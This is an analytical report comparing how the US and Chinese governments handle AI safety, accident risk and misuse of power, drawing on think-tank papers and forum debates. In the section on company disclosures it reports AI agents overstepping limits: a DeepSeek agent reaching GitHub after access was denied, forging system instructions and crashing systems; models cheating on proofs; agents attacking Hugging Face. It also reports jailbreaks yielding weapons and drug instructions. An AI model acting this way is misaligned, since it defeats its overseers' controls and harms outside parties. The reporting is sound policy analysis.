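Alex Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, attributes Beijing's safety diplomacy to a desire for international status. The State Council published China's first comprehensive AI plan in 2017, giving a stronger international position as the main benefit and treating security and economic growth as secondary. At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. He also spoke of a "lead goose effect", referring to the goose at the front of a V formation, which sets the course for those behind.

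Colville found the same motive in official commentary on a later version of the safety framework. According to an expert interpretation published alongside it, the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand globally. Xi's July speech also fits this pattern. In it, he announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries and headquarters in Shanghai. Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

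This shows what Beijing hopes to gain, but not that the safety work is fake. A government that wants to sell AI abroad has a good reason to make it safe, as long as buyers can tell whether it is. Colville's more damaging point is about what happens when the two aims conflict, as with open-weight models, which spread Chinese technology quickly but are hard to protect against misuse. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, Xi promised deeper open-source cooperation, which Colville thought made a reversal impossible.

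### CnAISDA as a test case

CnAISDA, China's partial counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a good test of the claim about status. Chinese scientists began raising concerns about advanced AI in the late 2010s. They gained influence in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction.

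Governments elsewhere set up AI safety institutes and formed a network without China. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was meant to get China included. Its organisers launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Its leading figures are well connected. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry and has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been included to provide administrative support or to speak for industry against the safety researchers.

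CnAISDA has almost no authority and cannot order a developer to submit a model or delay a release. Its members' leaders have "credibly claimed" government support, but there is no clear public account of the relationship. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that CnAISDA also began without its own budget or staff.

Singer and colleagues think the state backs the coalition mainly to take part in global discussions. A loose coalition lets Beijing do that without favouring one domestic institution over others or imposing binding safety requirements that might make Chinese developers less competitive. They also think many of the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophe, so their judgement of the state's motives should not be extended to those experts.

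The July 2025 World AI Conference was proposed as an early test of the influence of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but that DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing from the new list of signatories.

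CnAISDA gained a more prominent platform, but one of the country's best-known developers still felt free to stay away. Even the association's diplomatic role is now uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world organisation would replace it as China's main international vehicle for AI safety. On this evidence, critics are largely right that the state supports CnAISDA for status. The association did give worried experts better access to the leadership, which may help explain why some of their vocabulary has since appeared in leaders' speeches.

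### What companies publish, and what they don't

People outside China, including foreign buyers, would need published test results to judge whether Chinese models are safe, but there are few. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, nine of them by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

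That percentage needs careful interpretation because the companies may have run tests privately, the count includes years when AI was much less capable, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. It is harder to excuse a second finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model documentation for some of their major launches.

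Some older evidence suggests that the missing tests would have had poor results. In late 2025 Colville and his colleagues tried to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. They easily got instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it terminated their accounts for trying it. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a failure rate up to three times that of comparable models. The companies have since replaced both models, so this is better evidence of the standards at the time than of the safety of the latest releases.

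Newer evaluations are mixed. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests frontier models independently, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved but that there was no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Its archive, *AI Safety in China*, records both reports. It also records Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, so at least two companies were becoming more careful.

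Chinese developers have also been more open about their agents' behavior than the criticism of censorship would suggest. Colville reviewed their technical papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. DeepSeek reported that one of its agents reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had denied it access by other channels, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. MiniMax discussed how its models cheated on mathematical proofs but did not mention attempts to escape a sandbox.

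No Chinese company has reported a break-out from a properly secured sandbox or an attack on an outside party, and no independent evaluator has produced evidence of either. Colville, who now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts the public would hear of such an incident. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no general federal requirement to disclose them publicly either. But the public first learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and a Chinese victim might be unable to speak publicly.

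One small case shows how the state can narrow what companies disclose. Z.ai had kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, all of which it said were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Controlling this information makes sense for security, since attackers read these lists too, but outsiders also lost a way to see what the model could do.

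Open weights make secrecy more dangerous, because copies are already abroad when someone finds a fault. Schaefer estimates that about 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now build on Chinese ones. Open release also has defensive uses, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. Media reports in summer 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, though Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking know-how.

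China does worse on accepting checks than on any of the other tests. State-affiliated researchers can publish findings about products that embarrass companies. For example, the think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most coding models had insufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But there is no case of a Chinese evaluator, court or legislature keeping its powers after publishing a finding about AI that embarrassed Xi.

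### Engineers, researchers and binding rules

Many of China's senior officials have been engineers, and Xi himself studied chemical engineering, but this does not answer concerns about their secrecy or priorities. The same political system ran the zero-Covid policy, when officials widely ignored basic safety protocols, sometimes with fatal results, as the China Media Project recalls. Some defenders of China's leaders argue that their training helps them follow technical explanations of how complex systems fail more easily than most Western politicians do. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, but the argument is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the leadership cannot understand loss of control.

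China's growing body of safety research is a better reply. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia published a new edition in July 2026, and ChinaTalk reports that the field is still growing. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of the standards committee TC260. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*.

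Some researchers speak bluntly to the Party. On 30 September, Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's municipal government, wrote in Study Times, a Central Party School newspaper for training officials. He warned of a catastrophe comparable to Chernobyl and argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until scientists had established that people could control it. His choice of newspaper suggests that Chinese safety talk is not meant only to impress foreigners.

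This research partly answers the cheap-talk criticism, because years of work take more effort than a speech. It does less to answer the criticism about checks on the state, because researchers who depend on the state for their salaries are badly placed to investigate it. China also restricts other sources of funding. Its Charity Law puts charitable work under Party leadership, and another law requires foreign nonprofits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner. ChinaTalk concludes that independent safety research has "basically no money", compared with an estimated $250–600 million a year from Western philanthropy.

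The strongest reply is that Chinese rules bind companies. Sheehan thinks regulators have already built many of the tools they would need if the Party came to consider AI-enabled cyberattacks as serious a threat as political dissent. In May 2026 three agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

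Beijing has done more than talk about regulating AI. But it has so far used its rules mostly to control speech, so its record only partly answers the criticism that they were built for that purpose. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules still mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and that the new safety framework creates no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

None of these replies addresses secrecy. Schaefer, who defends Beijing against the charge that it ignores AI risk, expects it to handle a major AI incident as it handled COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what happened. Compulsory reporting might let officials in Beijing learn of such an incident quickly and contain it at home. But if the model's weights were public, people in other countries could keep running it without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

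## Which government would be the worse steward

People who compare the two governments often treat two questions as one: which is more likely to allow a catastrophe that nobody wanted, and which would do worse things with very powerful AI that it could control. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar distinction in September 2026 between his worry that people will lose control of AI systems and his worry that one person or company will gain too much power through them.

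Accident risk here means the risk of harms that a government does not want but fails to prevent. These include machine failures and crimes by others, such as a criminal making a pathogen with help from a badly guarded model. Misuse of power covers harms that leaders choose, such as using AI to track every dissident. The government more likely to misuse AI may not be the one more likely to allow accidents, since a cruel government can be more careful than a decent one.

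### Accident risk: is China more careful?

Some respectable observers think Beijing is the more careful government. Gregory Kulacki, who manages East Asian work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) that China's top officials "appear more concerned" about governing AI than US politicians do. He drew on a meeting in Tokyo where an expert from a leading Chinese university said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) interests some Chinese developers but does not drive Party policy. Most Chinese companies want products they can sell soon, such as factory robots. In the United States, a few very large companies are pursuing AGI under a government that prefers minimal regulation.

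If that is right, China is less likely to build the most dangerous systems first. But Kulacki relies heavily on one unnamed expert, and the official worry he describes is about social, cultural and political disruption. That fits Kyle Chan's view that Beijing mainly fears a mass movement against the Party. A government with that fear may still never check whether an AI agent could escape its developer's control.

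Another argument for Chinese caution came up on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that AGI would be better under the US government than under the Chinese Communist Party. One participant replied that autocrats fear any opposition, so they might be slower to build a superintelligent system that could become an opponent. Another cited the Soviet Union, which took large risks with its biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A dictator's fear of losing power could lead to either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether he is more afraid of the system or of a rival building it first.

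Erich Grunewald argued in the same thread that the world would be less likely to hear about near misses and reckless decisions if China led, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Someone objected that the top labs publish little wherever they are. That is partly true, but people outside the labs might also expose a problem. An American can freely publish an article calling Beijing the better steward. A Chinese writer can warn about superintelligence, as Zeng Yi did in a Party newspaper, but would take a serious risk by blaming Xi for an accident.

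The test results are not decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests after a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. But participants in the LessWrong thread cited a test by the technology company Cisco in which an earlier version of R1 failed to block any harmful prompts, while Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 percent. The gap was 86 points in one test and at most 14 in the other, depending on the models and the method. All these models are now old. The tests also compare companies, and they reflect on the two governments only because both allowed the models to be released.

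American companies build more capable models, so they are more likely to be the first to make one they cannot contain, even if they take more care. The July attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents. Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, which are easier for outsiders to misuse. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

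On this evidence, neither government can be called careful. A loss-of-control accident is currently more likely to come from the United States, while a model that helps a criminal or terrorist is more likely to come from China.

### Misuse of power: Amodei's case and Beijing's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down AI, but he does not want democracies to fall behind. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he wrote that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead.

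His company had explained why at greater length in May. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and this has limited how far they can go. Powerful AI could replace those people. Anthropic points out that the Party already uses AI to censor speech, and that in Xinjiang its security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Better models would make all of this cheaper.

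The paper also argues that a government could put a new military capability, such as finding software flaws, into use within weeks. If a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company would also profit from rules that held back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument closely.

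The point about human enforcers is the best part of the argument. Soldiers who refuse to fire and clerks who deliberately lose files have saved many people from their governments, and an obedient machine would do neither. But the point applies to any ruler who gets hold of such machines, including an American president, and not just to China's leaders.

The argument that repression at home implies danger abroad is weaker. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. "Authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own population, but foreigners should care more about whether it is aggressive. Anthropic partly answers this by saying that the Party hacks foreign governments and companies and sells surveillance technology to other autocrats. These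 are real harms outside China, though the United States has also spied on foreign leaders, including allies.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances still matter. Anthropic would answer that leads compound, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and use their models to build better ones. That could happen, but it has not yet turned a lead of six or seven months into anything like domination.

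Beijing's official reply was mostly about global AI governance, not which government would be the worse steward. Asked about the essay in September, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering" and "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt that governance and serve nobody's interest. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In a follow-up in the same paper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that even a "winner" could not escape AI's risks.

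Chen is right about accidents, because a pathogen or a runaway agent would not stop at the winning country's border. But Amodei fears a Chinese lead mainly because China might misuse its power, and Guo's call for everyone to work together does not address that fear. The complaint about containment is accurate, since Amodei does want to restrict what China can buy, but that doesn't settle whether his reasons are good.

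### What the forum debates turn on

Online debates about American and Chinese control of AGI involve a lot of speculation about distant futures, but that speculation rests on a few premises that readers can check, at least roughly, against how the two governments behave now.

Comparisons of the two governments usually start with elections and courts. Grunewald argues that voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could push an American AGI project towards responsible decisions, or stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power. Several participants doubted that these checks would hold under Trump. One of them, Thane Ruthenis, thought that earlier administrations might have kept acting democratically out of habit even with overwhelming power, but that this one was much more willing to push boundaries. Another conceded that the best argument for America was that Trump would leave office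 in under four years.

The American system has no reliable way to choose good leaders, but it removes bad ones on a schedule. China has no such schedule, and AI could keep a single ruler or party in power much longer than any has lasted before.

Entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed by much. If nobody could overthrow the Party, it might still allow people somewhat more freedom in daily life than they have today, because it would have less reason to police what they say. But freedom to criticise the government would be less valuable if criticism could never change it.

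Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about women, minorities and animals, and they probably still have serious moral blind spots. People who can argue openly and replace their leaders are more likely to find them. China's leaders have changed their worldview drastically more than once in the past hundred years, so today's Party values may not last forever. But such changes usually come when leaders die, lose a power struggle or run out of money, and very powerful AI might protect a regime from at least two of those.

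Some people think China would do better on redistribution. One participant in the thread argued that American productivity gains have gone to the very rich for 50 years while working-class wages stagnated, and expected the Party to share AI's wealth more fairly. Jackson Wagner found the evidence mixed. He credits Xi with a sincere interest in equality, including his "Common Prosperity" campaign, but also points to the repression in Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Governments have so far needed their people to work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, people who couldn't vote would depend on their rulers' generosity, which the rulers could withdraw.

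The premise about foreign intervention also favours China, or at least poses a problem for America's supporters. Ben, a participant, found American ideals more appealing but noted that Americans tend to regard them as true for everyone. A Chinese government might let foreigners live by their own philosophies as long as they did China no harm, while an American one might feel obliged to spread democracy, which he thought made a single power dominating the world more likely. This worry is reasonable for people who live in neither country, but it relies on a very generous assumption about how Beijing would define harm to China.

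Together, these premises favour the United States on misuse of power, mostly because its leaders have to leave office and its judges can rule against them. The advantage disappears if those two things stop being true.

### Two hard cases

Judge Lin's injunction in the Anthropic case works only because officials obey it. To defy the courts today, a president would need the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, and some would refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, their refusal would no longer matter, and Anthropic's warning about human enforcers would apply to Washington. A LessWrong participant, sanyer, argued more generally that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, undermining democratic checks.

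If the Trump administration defied the courts, the American advantage would depend only on whether the next election took place and whether the loser accepted the result. The administration has so far fought Anthropic through appeals and court filings, which suggests it still expects judges to matter. Defying the courts would change the comparison on accidents much less, because Congress has not passed a federal safety rule for frontier models that judges could enforce.

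A one-party state that strictly tested every frontier model before release and blocked those that failed would reduce accident risk more than a democracy that relied on voluntary testing by companies, provided the testers could safely report bad news to their superiors. That would be hard to ensure, because no opposition party or newspaper would be free to point out that the testing had become a formality. China's zero-Covid years showed how badly officials can neglect safety even when their leaders claim to put it first.

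Strict testing for loss of control would not reduce misuse of power, and could make it worse. These tests check whether a model does what its operators tell it to do, and in a one-party state, a model that passes is a more dependable tool for surveillance and censorship. So even if China's government is the more careful one, how it would use obedient AI still matters in judging which government would be the worse steward.

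### Limits on whoever holds the power

Some people refuse to choose between the two governments. Michael Dickens wrote in the LessWrong thread that he strongly suspected neither an AGI controlled by Trump nor one controlled by Altman would respect democracy, and that he had doubts about the heads of the other AI companies. On this view, both governments and the companies are unfit, and the sensible response is to limit what anyone can do with the technology.

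In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that worry him: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to a person over years, and AI advisers on strategy.

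Two of those closely resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop for the Defense Department, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A limit that exists only in a supplier's terms of use is therefore fragile, and the department reasonably complains that nobody elected the supplier. A statute against AI surveillance of the whole population would be harder to get round, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it.

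Outside inspection would help too. Amodei wants frontier companies to give teams of independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access employees have, so they can examine training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposes this mainly to catch unsafe practices, but evaluators with that much access might also catch a chief executive ordering AI researchers to make later systems secretly loyal to him, a danger sanyer raised.

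Congress, the courts or the states could limit an American president's use of AI, at least for now, but nobody in China could impose such limits on Xi. Limits that bind only democracies could give the worst government an advantage, depending on the limit. A ban on tracking the whole American population would not slow any lab's research. A ban on autonomous weapons could put the American military at a disadvantage if China kept building them, so it is much harder to justify without a similar promise from Beijing.

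### From a ranking to a policy

If China is the more accident-prone country, Americans benefit when Chinese developers test their models properly, and Washington should share testing methods that do not also make models more capable. If the United States is more accident-prone, Washington can make pre-release testing compulsory without China's agreement. People who think China would misuse AI worse have reason to protect the American lead through chip controls and better security against theft. Those who think American leaders would misuse it have reason to support legal limits at home. These four policies are compatible unless policymakers argue that keeping the lead requires skipping the tests.

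A simple sum shows why the two kinds of risk have to be weighed together. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if a given country leads, and let *m* be the harm its leaders would do with AI they controlled, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. Misuse matters only if the catastrophe does not happen, so the expected harm is

H = p + (1 − p) × m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless democracy has *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, while a careful dictatorship has *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.3. The democracy is the better choice, with a total of 0.28 against 0.37. But if racing raises the democracy's chance of catastrophe to 0.35, its total rises to about 0.42 and the dictatorship becomes the better choice, though neither government's character has changed.

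The formula also shows why some people consider the comparison irrelevant, since *m* stops mattering as *p* approaches 1. Mitchell Porter argued on LessWrong that the differences between human political systems are almost negligible beside a superintelligence, and Vladimir Nesov expected much the same outcome whoever built it first. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

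Even for someone who firmly prefers an American lead, whether racing is wise depends partly on how much worse a Chinese lead would be. A participant called R S gave the example of a 15 percent chance of doom under American leadership and 22 percent under Chinese. Suppose racing raised the chance of an American lead from 70 to 90 percent. The average danger would fall by 1.4 points, from 17.1 to 15.7 percent. If racing itself added more than 1.4 points of danger whichever country led, it would make things worse. Someone who also fears Chinese misuse of power would put the gap between the two outcomes higher. If the gap were 30 points, racing would make sense as long as it added less than 6 points of danger. That is a much stronger case for racing, but people who say the United States must win rarely say how much added danger they would accept.

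Anthropic accepts part of this. It warns in its paper that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its remedy is a lead so wide that nobody needs to hurry. That works only if the side in the lead slows down and China does not respond to the widening gap by taking more risks.

Amodei thinks spending "an extra year or two" on making models safer before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Even one year is longer than the American lead, which is why he also wants coordination with Beijing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says coordination cannot work because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If Sacks is right, a long American slowdown would be risky, but a month of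 compulsory testing would not.

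## The argument that growth and security interests align the two governments

Some analysts argue that safety rules need little trust, because each government has selfish reasons to prevent an AI disaster. If they are right, it matters much less whether Trump or Xi is a good steward. David Sacks, by contrast, thinks coordination with Beijing cannot work without trust or verification.

The argument has five steps:

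1. Each government relies on AI for economic growth. Washington commits itself to this in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and Beijing does so in the "AI Plus" policy of the State Council (2025).
2. A severe AI incident would damage that growth and the state's own security. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a left-leaning Washington think tank, makes this case for both countries.
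3. Rules and testing can lower the risk at a tolerable cost. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, points out that years of AI regulation did not dramatically slow innovation in China.
4. Even self-interested leaders will therefore adopt such rules. Sheehan thinks both governments can act on safety for the sake of their own national security, whatever the other one does.
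5. Because the dangers are alike, the two countries' rules will be alike too. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, comes closest to this view. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he writes that a "quiet convergence" on containing extreme risks might be possible.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of these people defends all of it. Sheehan and Greminger describe what the two governments could do, but the last two steps are predictions about what the governments will do. Sheehan would also reject the prediction of similar rules, since he does not expect the countries to move in lockstep.

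### Two different bets on growth

The White House published its plan in July 2025. In the introduction, three senior officials, including Sacks, predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The plan's main approach to growth is to remove obstacles. Agencies are to find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when they award discretionary funding. Other measures would speed up permits for data centres and encourage a "try-first" culture in industries that have been slow to adopt AI, such as health care.

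A month later, the State Council released AI Plus, which promotes AI in six fields, from scientific research and industry to public administration. The government wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, when it also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. Smart devices include cars, phones and household appliances, so China could meet much of this target without getting closer to the frontier. The Star reports that the leadership has chosen AI to drive the economy over the next decade.

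Both governments are relying on AI, but in different ways. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, the United States hopes that frontier models will soon raise productivity enormously, and investors have spent historic sums on that hope. CSIS reports that without spending on data-centre equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That figure probably exaggerates the dependence, because some of the money would have gone into other investments. Still, a collapse of confidence in AI would hurt the whole economy.

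China has spread smaller investments across manufacturing and consumer products. In 2024 it had about 2 million factory robots operating, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States. Whether China leads in AI use more generally is less clear. In one survey cited by CSIS, 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI, but Microsoft later estimated that 26 percent of working-age Americans and 15 percent of working-age Chinese used AI.

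The first step of the argument is therefore sound, but the difference between the two bets causes problems later. A rule delaying the release of frontier models would hurt Washington more, since American investors are paying for those models, while a rule keeping poorly tested agents out of factories and phones would hurt Beijing more, since it has set targets for deploying agents there.

### What a severe incident would cost

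The Center for American Progress warns that cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI could all hurt an economy. They would also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, which it values more than growth. The Center argues that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could endanger the Party's rule, and that Beijing probably fears American labs more than its own. It expects the Party to believe that Chinese developers are under control, but that pressure from investors might lead an American company to rush out a dangerous model.

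The Center is interpreting the Party's interests here, and it cites no Chinese document that ranks the threats this way. But official documents indicate that both governments expect serious harm. The *2025 AI Action Plan* is enthusiastic about AI but warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also calls for including AI in the government's emergency response plans. China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

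An AI incident that starts abroad could still do damage at home. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, treats the safety of AI systems as an American concern wherever they are built. Daniel Castro makes a similar point in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), comparing AI safety work with US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

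Harm could also spread through business ties. CSIS notes that the American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, and that 286 Chinese companies have listed shares in the United States. A serious fault in Qwen would affect Airbnb's customer service, and a crash on the American stock market would hurt Chinese companies that raise money there.

It is harder to show that leaders feel these potential losses. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed researchers and officials, but it did not noticeably slow either economy. A president or Party secretary thinking about a safety rule has to imagine a much larger event that has never happened, while companies can describe in detail what the rule would cost them. The second step is probably true as a statement about national interests, but less certain as a description of what leaders believe.

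### Whether rules are worth their price

China offers the best evidence that a country can regulate AI and keep innovating. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators built the world's most extensive AI rules over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks Washington could learn from the system while rejecting the censorship it serves.

But those rules mainly covered content. They show that a country can test models on a large scale and still have a strong industry, which answers the common complaint that any compulsory system would be ruinous. They are not evidence that testing prevents severe incidents, and Sheehan himself says that the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. The third step needs rules that are both affordable and effective, and there is much better evidence that they can be affordable than that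 they can be effective.

Some individual measures seem worthwhile. The AI Action Plan calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this requirement to be enforced rather than relying on promises. This would make it harder for someone to use a model's advice to make a pathogen, without delaying the release of any model.

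Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad. They note that the United States won prestige in space partly by leading institutions that other countries could join. Their argument is plausible for customers such as banks and hospitals, but a buyer who mainly wants a cheap model that runs on private machines may care much less about safety.

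A government that accepts all this may still prefer to wait. The White House wrote in its plan that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, an American comparison of the US plan with a Chinese plan for global AI governance, finds the same attitude in both governments. They seem to think they can secure a competitive advantage first and manage the risks afterwards, and neither wants strong safety measures that its competitors might ignore.

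Waiting can be sensible because regulators learn which rules work and avoid burdening an industry over dangers that never appear. But it depends on the early accidents being small enough to learn from. If the first serious incident is a pandemic or an attack that shuts down a power grid, what regulators learn from it will come too late to justify the harm.

### Zhang's account of the Party

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies how China regulates technology, shows why a government that wants growth may end up with weak safety rules. In a short account of the same research, Zhang writes that the Party seeks legitimacy from growth, stability and nationalism, and regulates AI with all three in mind.

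Censorship protects stability, and rules against severe accidents would too, but when Zhang was writing, AI had not yet caused harm that threatened the regime, and its larger risks were still speculative. The drawbacks of strict regulation were much easier to see. A crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 had frightened investors, and by 2023 the economy was in a slump. American export controls had also made progress in AI a test of national strength. Zhang concludes that Beijing had good reason to control information strictly and regulate the industry lightly.

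The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data, buys their products and sets industrial policy. Zhang thinks it therefore lacks a strong commitment to regulating them. An expensive rule might reduce the value of the state's investments and make its targets harder to meet.

Zhang also explains how apparently strict laws can encourage an industry. In China, Party policy takes precedence over the law, so companies and local officials read a new law partly as a signal of what the leadership wants. The generative AI measures of 2023 required public-facing services that could shape opinion to pass a security assessment, but exempted internal use and products sold only to businesses. Zhang reads the measures as a strong sign of support for growth. Courts can send the same signal. When a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image that year, the presiding judge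 said doing so would encourage people to use AI in creative work.

The exemption for internal use matters for severe risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal models under test, so a rule that applies only to public services would not have covered them.

Zhang's greatest worry is that Beijing will react late. Bad news travels poorly up a hierarchy, especially when everyone in it has orders to promote the technology. By the time top leaders understand a problem, it may be very hard to reverse. Zhang gives China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market as examples.

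The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises a cycle that Zhang sees in Chinese regulation. The government gives companies room to grow, then suddenly becomes strict, and later relaxes again. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, expanded freely for years before they faced antitrust penalties in 2020.

Zhang's account seriously challenges the alignment argument because it starts from the same interests and concludes that they lead to lenient rules. Both accounts can still be right at different times. If Party leaders saw a severe AI accident as a threat to stability, the motives Zhang describes would push them towards strict regulation. Beijing's newer safety documents suggest that its view of the danger has changed since 2024. But if the old cycle holds, tough rules would come after a scare and might not last.

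### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan proposes that rivals reduce the risk without first becoming friends. Each country would keep developing AI while making it safer, because it considers this essential to its own national security. Leaders would therefore make the most important decisions within their own countries. He expects them to follow a "cold calculus" of national and political self-interest, and treats a binding agreement between the two countries as a bonus.

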